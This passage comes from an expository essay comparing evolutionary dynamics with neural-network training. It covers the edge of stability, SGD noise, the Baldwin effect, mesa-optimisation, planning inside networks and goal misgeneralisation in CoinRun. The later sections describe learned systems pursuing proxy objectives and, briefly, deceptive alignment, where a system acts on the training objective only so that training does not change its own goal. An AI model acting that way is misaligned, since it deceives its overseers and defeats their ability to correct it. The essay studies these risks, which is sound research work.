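When mutations are frequent, the population becomes a cloud of related genotypes, and the cloud with the fastest overall growth wins. Let w be the fitness of a genotype in the absence of mutation, U the average number of new mutations in each offspring, and ν the share of mutations that are neutral. If all the others are lethal, an offspring survives its mutations with probability exp(−U(1 − ν)), so the growth of the cloud is

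w · exp(−U(1 − ν)).

The table compares a high peak where no mutation is neutral with a lower peak where half are.

| Mutations per offspring, U | Growth at fitness 10, none neutral | Growth at fitness 8, half neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.05 | 7.61 |
| 0.45 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 4.85 |

The population settles on the lower peak once U exceeds about 0.45, a result known as survival of the flattest. Drift doesn't cause this, since the calculation also holds for an infinite population.

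*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested the idea on computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. The researchers started a pair of populations from each of 40 ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the higher rate. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program always won when mutations were rare and lost when they were frequent.

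This is a demanding test because it uses the 12 most unequal pairs. Wilke and Adami (2003) report in *Evolution of mutational robustness* that in two of the pairs, the faster program was more than ten times as fast as its rival but still lost at high mutation rates. They add that the decline in each strain's mean fitness as mutation increases predicts the mutation rate at which the winner changes.

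Evidence from living things was much weaker at the time. RNA viruses are the obvious candidates, because they can acquire about one mutation per genome per generation, but virologists had no clear case of a slower virus beating a faster one for this reason. In the most cited experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it started at one tenth of the population but not when it started at one thousandth. Drift or frequency-dependent selection could explain that result equally well.

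Frequent mutation can favour some genotypes over others even when all the surviving genotypes are equally fit. Suppose a neutral network consists of three genotypes in a row, where the middle one has two neutral neighbours and each end has one. A large population ends up with 41 per cent at the middle genotype and 29 per cent at each end, because the middle genotype loses fewer offspring to lethal mutations.

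### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Gradient descent on the full data has no noise, but its step size can also determine where it goes. On a quadratic loss with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the parameter overshoots the minimum by more with each step, as in the first section's example. With a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200.

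The sharpness of a neural network's loss, meaning its largest curvature, usually rises during training, and nobody has fully explained why. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness passed 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters began to swing from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, the swings grew, and the loss went up. On a quadratic function with that sharpness, the swings would have grown forever. Here the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. Similar episodes followed for the rest of training, while the sharpness stayed near 200 and the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

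A function with two variables shows why the sharpness drops:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ½y.

Here x is the position across a valley and y is the curvature across it. On the valley floor, where x is zero, the loss falls as y rises, so training moves towards higher curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − ηy)x and y_new = y + ½η(1 − x²).

While x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the swings in x grow, and when x is beyond 1 or −1, y starts to fall. With a learning rate of 0.1, x can alternate between 1 and −1 while y stays at 20, and with a learning rate of 0.05, y stays at 40. If the steps were infinitely small and the process started on the valley floor, y would rise without limit, so the step size determines where y stops rising.

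### The central flow

The same mechanism works in networks with many parameters. If the parameters swing along the sharpest direction with a mean squared size of σ², the gradient averaged over the swings is approximately ∇L + (σ²/2)∇S. Cohen and colleagues use this to describe the smoothed path w̄ of the parameters, which they call the central flow:

dw̄/dt = −η[∇L + (σ²/2)∇S].

While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the flow is ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps. If the sharpness is at 2/η and would otherwise rise, σ² has to be just large enough to stop it, which gives

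σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|².

In the two-variable example, ∇L is −½ along y and ∇S is 1, so σ² is 1, as it should be for swings between 1 and −1.

Training therefore follows the path of steepest descent within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. When it reaches the boundary, it moves along the boundary in whatever direction still lowers the loss. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives an example in which the valley floor is a plane, the sharpness is 3 plus the distance from a central point, and the loss falls steadily to the right. With a learning rate of η = 0.3, the permitted region is a disc of radius 3.67, and the loss is lowest at its rightmost point. A smaller learning rate would make the disc larger and allow a lower loss.

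The central flow also restores the loss as a Lyapunov function. The loss along the smoothed path never rises, although the recorded loss goes up and down. The recorded loss is higher on average by about σ²/η, because the parameters are usually on the sides of the valley.

Cohen and colleagues derived the flow informally and then compared its numerical predictions with training runs. The predictions followed the runs closely over long periods, for several kinds of network and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Ordinary gradient flow, the path training would take with infinitely small steps, diverged from the path training actually took.

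Two papers from 2026 explain why the equation works. Berthier derives it as a limit for losses made up of a steep valley and a slight tilt of size ε. Swings across the valley take a step or two, rises and falls in sharpness take about 1/√ε steps (100 if ε = 0.0001), and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps (10,000). The derivation is not a rigorous proof, and it assumes that the smoothed path stays within the sharpness limit. Berthier says that in some artificial examples both this assumption and the prediction fail.

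Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two successive positions, w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/2η.

Its stationary points are the positions where gradient descent stops and the pairs of positions it alternates between. Regis and Chewi recover the central flow from this function and derive new versions for momentum methods and Adam. These versions also tracked the training of typical networks. The numerical tests remain the best evidence for real networks, since neither derivation proves that a given network satisfies its assumptions. The equations describe training on the full data. Researchers have observed similar behaviour in SGD, but deriving a central flow for SGD is still an open problem.

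### The effective penalty from SGD noise

Noise in SGD also keeps the parameters away from the valley floor, so it can push them towards lower curvature in much the same way. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) starts with the loss ½λ(x)y². Every point with y = 0 has zero loss, but the curvature λ varies along the valley.

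If noise of strength Δ acts across the valley, the average of y² is Δ/λ. The average slope along the valley is then λ′Δ/2λ, where λ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with x. Training drifts down this slope, towards flatter points. In the long run, the probability of being near x is proportional to

λ(x)^(−κ/2),

where κ is the strength of the noise across the valley divided by its strength along it. Suppose that the curvature is 1 at one point and 4 at another. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, training is twice as likely to be near the flatter point, simply because the valley is wider there. If the noise is three times as strong across the valley, it is eight times as likely. Measurements on real networks show that SGD noise does tend to be stronger in sharp directions. Yang and colleagues describe the extra preference as a penalty on the loss, equal to ½Δ(κ −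 1) ln λ.

A real loss may not be exactly level along the valley, so this preference for flatness can conflict with minimising the loss. The paper's second model has its lowest loss at x = 0, where the curvature is 8, and its flattest points at 1 and −1, where the curvature is 7. Each batch has a slightly shifted copy of the loss. The outcome depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the strength of the batch noise. When this product was below 0.0005, training ended at the lowest loss. Above that value, it ended at flatter points with a slightly higher loss, and with far more noise it diverged. The model has only two parameters, but it shows how changing the learning rate or batch size can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

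### How SGD noise differs from genetic drift

If SGD noise had the same strength Δ everywhere and in every direction, its long-run distribution would be proportional to e^(−L/Δ). This has the same form as f^k, with negative loss in place of log fitness and 1/Δ in place of k. SGD would favour wide valleys much as a small population favours whichever fitness level has the most genotypes.

Actual SGD noise arises because the gradient differs between training examples, so it depends on the data and on the network's current weights. If a network fits every example perfectly under squared loss, the gradient is zero for every batch and the noise disappears. Genetic drift depends on population size and allele frequencies. For an allele with frequency p among N copies, the random change in one generation has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, regardless of the fitness landscape. Drift stops when everyone has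 the same allele and resumes when a new mutation appears. Grimmer's formula for the noise in an evolving group uses the mutation rate and the learning rate, and it also has no term for the data.

The rare-mutation model and SGD also move differently in the long run. In the rare-mutation model, moves between any two genotypes are equally frequent in both directions. Yang and colleagues calculated that, under SGD noise, the average movement of the parameters keeps circulating in loops around the final solution. Knowing exactly where SGD spends its time is therefore not enough to work out how it moves.

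### Implicit bias in classification

Training may also favour one solution when there is no noise. Suppose a straight boundary can separate two classes of examples. Let z be an example's list of inputs, with all signs reversed if the example belongs to the second class. A linear classifier with parameters w is right when w · z is positive, and the usual loss for the example is log(1 + e^(−w·z)). Once every example is on the correct side, making w longer always lowers the loss, so w grows forever. The loss does not determine the direction w ends up pointing in.

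Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest w · z as large as possible for a given length of w. An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its w · z grows, so the examples closest to the boundary eventually determine the direction. The error in direction shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

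Suppose there are two examples, z = (3, 1) and z = (2, 8). Gradient descent approaches the direction (3, 1), because the first example is closer to the boundary. When Adam uses all the data, its rescaling makes it raise both parameters about equally, so it approaches the direction (1, 1). Both directions classify the training examples correctly and can make the loss as small as we like. But for a new input of (1, −2), the direction (3, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1 and (1, 1) gives 1 − 2 = −1, so they put it in different classes.

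Chen Fan, Mark Schmidt and Christos Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that Adam, run on the full data, maximises the margin for a given size of the largest parameter. They obtained a similar result for Muon, a newer optimiser that treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes the update equally strong in all of the matrix's principal directions. Muon maximises the margin for a given largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. In these cases, the choice of distance measure affects both the path training takes and the solution it reaches.

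Batch noise can change this bias. In 2025, Beomhan Baek, Minhak Song and Chulhee Yun showed that on some data sets, Adam with one example per step approaches the same direction as gradient descent. All these theorems are about linear classifiers, so they do not establish what Adam or Muon favours in a deep network. The edge of stability does carry over to deep networks, and Regis and Chewi cite work from 2026 that extends it to gradient descent under other measures of distance, a family of methods that includes Muon.

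### Whether flat solutions generalise

A solution generalises if it performs well on data not used in training. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which flatter solutions generalised better. One reason to expect this is that, if new data moves the minimum by a small distance δ in the sharpest direction, the loss at the trained parameters rises by about ½Sδ², which is less when the sharpness S is low.

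Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a strong objection in 2017. In the tiny network from the section on landscapes, whose loss is ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness at any solution is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks compute the same function and so perform equally well on any new data. Many larger networks allow the same rescaling between layers, so every flat solution has a sharp version. The argument above fails because δ also depends on the parameters. The same change in the data moves the minimum a shorter distance at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

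One reply is that training does not reach all these versions equally often. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent can't remain where the sharpness exceeds 40, which rules out (10, 0.1). Low sharpness may be evidence about how the network was trained, even though it is not a property of the function. Another reply is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect. If we consider proportional rather than absolute changes in a and b, the curvature is 2 at both points.

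This second reply solves the mathematical problem, but the corrected measures do not predict generalisation reliably. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested many of them in 2023, mainly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sharpness correlated poorly with generalisation and often reflected the learning rate instead. In several cases the sharper solutions did better on data from a different source. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy, meaning that several parts of a network recognise the same feature. The evidence supports flatness as a sign of good generalisation in some settings, but not as a general cause of it.

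Dinh's objection has less force in biology. A modeller can rescale a network's parameters at will, whereas the chemistry of DNA determines which mutations occur and how often. The share of neutral mutations is therefore a property of the organism. However, survival of the flattest explains only robustness to mutation, not good performance in a new environment.

### A population that samples its environments

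*Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) proposes a way for evolution to favour performance in new environments. In its model, each individual encounters one of several local environments at random in each generation. It reproduces according to its fitness in that environment, and its offspring draw new environments and may mutate. Each local environment resembles one of SGD's mini-batches (small batches of data).

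When mean fitness is close to 1, selection in this model acts approximately on

f − V/N,

where f is a genotype's average fitness over the environments, V is the variance of its fitness between them and N is the population size. Suppose a specialist has an average fitness of 1.002 and a variance of 0.5, while a generalist has a fitness of 1 everywhere. With 100 individuals the specialist's penalty is 0.005, so selection favours the generalist. With 1,000 individuals it is 0.0005, and the specialist has the advantage.

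The penalty is small because individuals draw their environments independently, so good and bad luck largely cancel out across the population. If the whole population shared one environment each generation, the penalty would be about half the variance at any population size. This is why Brandon's alternating organisms lose to his steady ones. Mini-batch training is closer to this shared case in one respect, since a single batch affects the whole model at each step.

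Ferretti and colleagues simulated 128 individuals with eight-site genotypes. Four sites had the same effect in every environment, and the effects of the other four varied. The population that sampled its environments had more generalists and a lower mean fitness in those environments than a population evolving on the average landscape. Its genotypes also tended to lie in flatter regions, where a mutation leads to a genotype of similar fitness.

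This effect was larger than the penalty alone would suggest. Ferretti and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, which is stronger when fitness varies more between environments. The effective population size is roughly

N / (1 + V/f²),

so a variance equal to the squared average fitness reduces 128 individuals to the equivalent of 64. Chance then moves the population away from high-variance genotypes more readily than from steady ones. The model therefore predicts the largest benefit in populations of intermediate size, and only when the genotypes with the highest average fitness also vary the most. A laboratory test could vary how many environments each generation meets while keeping their average the same.

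The population can only respond to differences among the environments it has encountered. Ferretti and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose inputs average (2, 5, 0, 0) in one training environment, (2, 0, 5, 0) in another and (2, 0, 0, 5) in a new environment. A classifier that uses only the first input scores 2 in all three. One that uses only the second and third inputs, weighted equally, scores about 3.5 in both training environments and zero in the new one. Neither classifier's average score varies between the training environments, so a penalty on that variation would not favour the one that generalises.

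## Separating the outer objective from the inner objective

The classifier at the end of the last section fails in a new environment because it relies on the wrong inputs. A system that chooses between actions can also fail by choosing very well according to the wrong standard. This can happen when selection or training produces a system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it looks for the best available action by a standard of its own.

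### The two-level problem

Let θ stand for the settings that the outer process chooses, such as genes or network parameters, and let a stand for an action. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, write the problem in essentially this form:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_outer(a_θ)], where a_θ = argmax_a O_inner(a | θ).

Here argmax means the choice that makes the quantity after it as large as possible, and E is an average over the situations that arise. The outer process scores only the actions, so two systems with different inner objectives get the same score if they act alike.

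Suppose selection favours foragers that eat nutritious food, and a forager has learned to choose whatever is sweetest.

| Food | Sweetness (inner objective) | Nutrition (outer objective) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | 5 | 5 |
| Leaves | 1 | 2 |
| Sweetener | 9 | 0 |

When only fruit and leaves are available, the forager picks fruit, which is also the most nutritious choice. When the sweetener is added, the forager's search still works perfectly, so it picks the sweetener and gets no nutrition. This is worse than choosing at random among the three foods, which would give an average of 2.3.

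Selection may even have favoured this forager over one that maximised nutrition directly. If judging nutrition uses up half a unit per meal, the nutrition maximiser nets 4.5 units and the sweetness maximiser gets 5. Once the sweetener is present at a share q of meals, the sweetness maximiser averages 5(1 − q), which is more than 4.5 as long as q is below 10 per cent.

A forager with the fixed rule "eat fruit" would ignore the sweetener and get 5. But suppose there is no fruit, only leaves and an unfamiliar root with a sweetness of 3 and a nutrition of 4. The fixed rule doesn't cover this case, while the sweetness maximiser correctly picks the root. Searching for the sweetest food works better than a fixed rule in new situations, as long as sweeter foods are also more nutritious.

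### Three cases of nesting

The two levels occur in at least three settings, which differ in where the inner standard comes from.

| Case | Outer process | Inner process | Inner standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime learning | Selection changes genes | An animal learns | Pleasure, pain and other signals from a nervous system that genes help to build |
| Meta-learning | Slow training sets a starting point or a learning rule | The model adapts quickly to one task | Usually a loss that a researcher writes down |
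| Learned search | Training sets a network's parameters | The network searches as it runs | Whatever training happened to produce |

Meta-learning means training a system to learn. Suppose half of all tasks have the loss ½(w − 1)² and the other half ½(w − 3)², and the model takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 on each new task. The outer process chooses the starting value of w that gives the lowest average loss after that step, which is 2. One step from there reduces the loss on either task from ½ to ⅛.

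In this example the researcher writes the inner learning rule, but in other work outer training has to find it. Hubinger and colleagues cite two projects that trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on many reinforcement learning tasks. The networks could then handle new tasks without any change to their parameters, and the researchers concluded that the networks had acquired a learning procedure of their own.

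### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

An inner process can also change how the outer one searches. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, an idea now known as the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan tested it with a deliberately extreme simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each organism has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. The allele 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism sets by guessing. Only one arrangement is useful, and we can assume it is the one with every connection present. An organism tries random switch settings up to 1,000 times and stops if it finds that arrangement. Its offspring inherit the alleles but not the switch settings.

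Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the remaining details. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the alleles are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?. An organism that succeeds on guess g has fitness

1 + 19(1 − g/1000).

One that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all the right connections has a fitness of 20.

Without learning, the landscape is flat apart from a single spike, and learning surrounds that spike with a slope. An organism with ten correct alleles and ten switches has an average fitness of about 7.9, because it often finds the answer within 1,000 guesses. With five switches the average is 19.4, and with two it is 19.9. Only about three of the original 1,000 organisms have no 0 allele, but selection can start from those three.

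*How to Shift Bias* reports that average fitness was about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning. The 0 alleles disappeared, but many ? alleles remained. Hinton and Nowlan explain that selection barely favours genetically fixing the last few connections, because an organism can guess them almost at once.

They also report that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argue that it could not, because mating would break up a correct genotype faster than it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, show that this argument is wrong. A correct genotype has on average 20/19 correct offspring, slightly more than one. In their simulations without learning, the correct genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs, although they made the problem easier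 by starting with half of the alleles correct.

Fontanari and Santos add that the original result showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. For the full Baldwin effect, genes have to replace the learning. They ran the simulation until the population became uniform and found that the fully correct genotype took over in 16.7 per cent of runs with learning. Without learning, they put the chance at about one in ten million, extrapolating from runs that started with more correct alleles. So the original conclusion holds for the original starting frequencies, with much better evidence than the 1987 paper provided.

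Their results also show a conflict between levels. The correct genotype is most likely to take over when organisms get about 250 guesses, because with more guesses learning becomes so easy that it removes the pressure on the genes. Yet individuals with more guesses are fitter, so selection increases the number.

Hinton and Nowlan note that their organisms must be able to recognise the right network when they find it. This recognition is an inner objective, and in their model it agrees exactly with fitness, the outer objective. The simulation therefore shows that learning can help selection find a solution, but not what happens if the two objectives differ.

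### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues study networks whose inner objective might differ from the outer one. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They call the outer process the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the trained model is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its inner objective the mesa-objective.

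This definition depends on how a system works, so good results alone don't make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search. Most image classifiers are likewise products of optimisation that do not themselves optimise.

The behavioural objective is the one we would infer from a system's actions. Every system has one, though it may be as uninformative as "behave like a bottle cap". When the forager has only fruit and leaves to choose from, its behaviour fits maximising sweetness, maximising nutrition and always eating fruit equally well. Seeing it eat the sweetener rules out maximising nutrition, but by then the harm has already happened.

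Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with evolution, which produced people who pursue goals other than spreading their genes and may decide not to have children. They say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, so their claims about machine learning need other arguments to support them.

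### Conditions that favour learned search

The main argument is about variety. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. The outer process has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. If building a system that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and the outer process spreads the rest evenly over the N situations, each situation receives

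(P − f(x))/N + x.

The system can direct all of its search at the situation it is in, so x is not divided by N. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best choice with 4 situations is x = 2, which gives 26 bits per situation, only slightly more than the 25 available without search. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which uses the whole budget and gives 10 bits per situation instead of 5.

The outcome depends heavily on f. If a search procedure needs 60 bits of machinery before it does anything useful, search is no longer the better option with 10 situations (6.5 bits with search, 10 without), but it still is with 20 (6.3 against 5). Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model, and nobody has measured f for a real network.

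A bias towards simplicity also favours search. A description of every turn in a long maze may be longer than a program that can solve any maze, so a training method biased towards short descriptions might find the program even if it trains on only one maze. Large models and models with memory can represent more complicated procedures, which makes search more likely. Penalising the time a model takes makes it less likely, because stored rules are faster.

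A useful search procedure must also be reachable by small steps. If a partial planner is no better than none, gradient descent has no slope to follow towards a complete one. Learning removed this difficulty in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, and large networks may avoid it if their spare parameters provide other routes to a complete planner.

### Kinds of proxy

A system that does search may have an inner objective that matches the outer one only during training. Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, using the example of a cleaning robot rewarded in training for clean floors.

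In side-effect alignment, pursuing the inner objective raises the outer one. A robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well, until it has the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. In instrumental alignment, raising the outer objective is a means to the inner one. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor if that is where the dust is, but it would collect more by emptying a plant pot. More generally, some third factor may raise both objectives. For the forager, ripeness makes fruit both sweeter and more nutritious.

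The two objectives can also differ without a proxy. The network may be unable to represent the outer objective exactly, or it may pursue a different objective that happens to produce good results because of its mistakes. For example, a robot that minimises the amount of matter in existence would clean well if it wrongly treated vacuumed dirt as destroyed, but its behaviour would get worse once it corrected that mistake.

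Proxies have two advantages in training. They save computation, such as the half unit the sweetness maximiser saved at each meal. They can also be simpler to specify, because they refer to things the system can observe. Early humans, for example, could taste food but could not perceive DNA.

More training data may not help. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But a system that maximises button presses behaves the same as one that maximises lamplight, so training on behaviour does not favour either. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system acts on the outer objective during training only to keep training from changing its own objective.

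### In-context learning as gradient descent

All this was theoretical in 2019, but researchers have since looked for optimisers inside trained networks. Much of the work concerns in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. The models are transformers, which contain attention layers. For each position in the input, an attention layer compares a list of numbers called a query with a key from each of the other positions. It then adds up the values from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query.

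von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that this can be the same calculation as a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and a model predicts y as wx. Starting from w = 0, one step on the squared loss changes the prediction for x from zero to

(η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢx.

A simplified attention layer, without the usual rescaling of the matches, computes the same sum when its values are yᵢ, its keys are xᵢ and its query is x. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, both give 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, the correct answer.

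The experiment tested whether training finds this solution. The team trained a single simplified layer on random linear problems, each with ten examples and ten input variables, then compared its predictions on 10,000 new problems with those of one well-tuned step of gradient descent. The predictions were almost identical, and both methods got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After rescaling, averaging the trained parameters with the hand-built ones did not increase the loss. Networks with more layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also corrects for curvature.

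Those networks had been trained specifically to learn from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), the networks only had to predict the next item in artificial sequences, as language models do with text. For simple sequences, the proposed inner objective is

Σ ½|s_next − Φs|²,

summed over the items so far. Here Φ is a temporary model of the current sequence, which exists in the network's activity and not in its parameters. The theory predicts that early layers should first join each item to the one before it. Trained networks did this, since a simple linear readout could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

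Later results limit the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to perform a step of gradient descent if the data satisfy a certain condition, but generally does not learn plain gradient descent otherwise. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that transformers use higher-order methods, which account for curvature, instead of gradient descent.

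The evidence from real language models is weaker still. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B. The order of the examples affected the two processes differently, and the processes changed the model's outputs in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

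Similarity scores can also mislead. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained transformers scored as well as trained ones, so a good score may not reflect anything the model has learned. It also points out that when a model reads examples, its early layers can't use results from later ones, whereas backpropagation sends information from later layers to earlier ones. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that research on standard transformers has mostly used prompts made of input–output pairs, and most text doesn't take that form.

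The small networks are therefore good evidence that training can produce an optimisation algorithm. But their inner objective is to fit the examples in the input, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they compare actions by their effects on the world, as the forager does with food.

### Planning in game-playing networks

Games are a better place to look for that kind of search. A stored rule maps a position directly to a move. A search generates several candidate plans, predicts where each leads and compares the results to choose a move. Either can produce strong play, so strong play doesn't show which one a model uses. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on ten million chess games labelled by the engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in online blitz games without any search program attached. It may have stored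 the results of Stockfish's searches as rules or looked ahead internally.

Also in 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside the chess program Leela. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple classifier could identify Leela's best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Changing the activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it could follow one promising line without comparing it with others.

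The strongest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on it with no planning algorithm built in, and found that extra computation before the first move helped it solve more levels. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues located plans in the network's activity, square by square, and when they altered those plans, the network followed the altered versions.

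Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism that year in a version with 1.29 million parameters. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so an alternative can take over. The strength of the activity determines which path survives, much as a score would. This comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although the network handles each box separately and nobody has found a single explicit objective inside it.

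### Planning in language models

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied rhyming couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

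The model therefore has more than one candidate target, selects one, and writes towards it. The experiment does not show whether the model predicts how each candidate would turn out or whether learned associations determine which one becomes stronger.

Other models do this less reliably. Jatin Nainani and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the same kind of poem without planning the ending. It planned in some programming tasks but not in similar ones. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) compared Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and found that planning increased with size. In the models that planned, activity representing an upcoming word such as "accountant" made the model write "an" before it instead of "a". Even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

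Language models can also search in the text they write. A model working on the number puzzles from Qiu and colleagues' experiments might write out one sum after another and check each against the target. This is a search over candidates, but its objective comes from the question and may change with the next prompt. The search is therefore not necessarily evidence of an objective that lasts from one task to the next.

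### What counts as an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the term "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. Other definitions are based on results. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the actual one. If only one in 1,024 is, the system has achieved ten bits of optimisation. In 2020 Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so after disturbances.

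| Definition | Bottle cap | Gradient descent | Natural selection | Forager that always eats fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal search with an explicit objective | No | Yes | No, if read strictly | No |
| Rare, highly ranked outcomes | Yes | Yes, if the loss ends up low | Yes, if the ranking is by adaptation | Yes |
| Robust movement towards target states | No, since spilled water stays out | Yes, in ordinary conditions | In some cases | Yes, if it finds its way back to fruit |

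As the entries for natural selection show, whether it counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. Nothing in a natural population represents fitness, so selection fails Hubinger and colleagues' test, even though it is their example of a base optimiser. Under Flint's definition, the sickle-cell population qualifies because it returns to the same allele frequency after a disturbance, but the rock-paper-scissors population, which cycles forever, does not.

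The internal definition is also hard to apply to single attention layers. The sum that gave the answer 6 is both a step of gradient descent on a squared loss and a weighted sum of the example answers, and the layer never calculates the loss. Whether the layer "represents" an objective depends on which description we use.

An experiment can avoid part of this dispute by testing whether the forager's objective is separate from its search procedure. Suppose researchers could change what the forager maximises from sweetness to nutrition, and nothing else. If it then picked fruit over the sweetener, and the root over the leaves, it would be using its old search procedure with a new objective. A forager made of stored rules would have no separate objective to change, so researchers would have to correct each rule individually.

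## Predicting and testing what a trained system pursues

Researchers can rarely change a system's objective without changing anything else, so they usually have to infer the objective from behaviour. Behaviour in training isn't enough to identify the objective, because every objective that leads to the same scored actions fits the training record equally well. In the same way, sweetness and nutrition both fitted the forager's choices when it had only fruit and leaves.

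A single situation in which two objectives predict different actions can distinguish between them. More data from situations where they predict the same action doesn't help, as with the button and the lamp.

This ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that merely acts incompetently in a new environment is not an example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation formally and proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce it.

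### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

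The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

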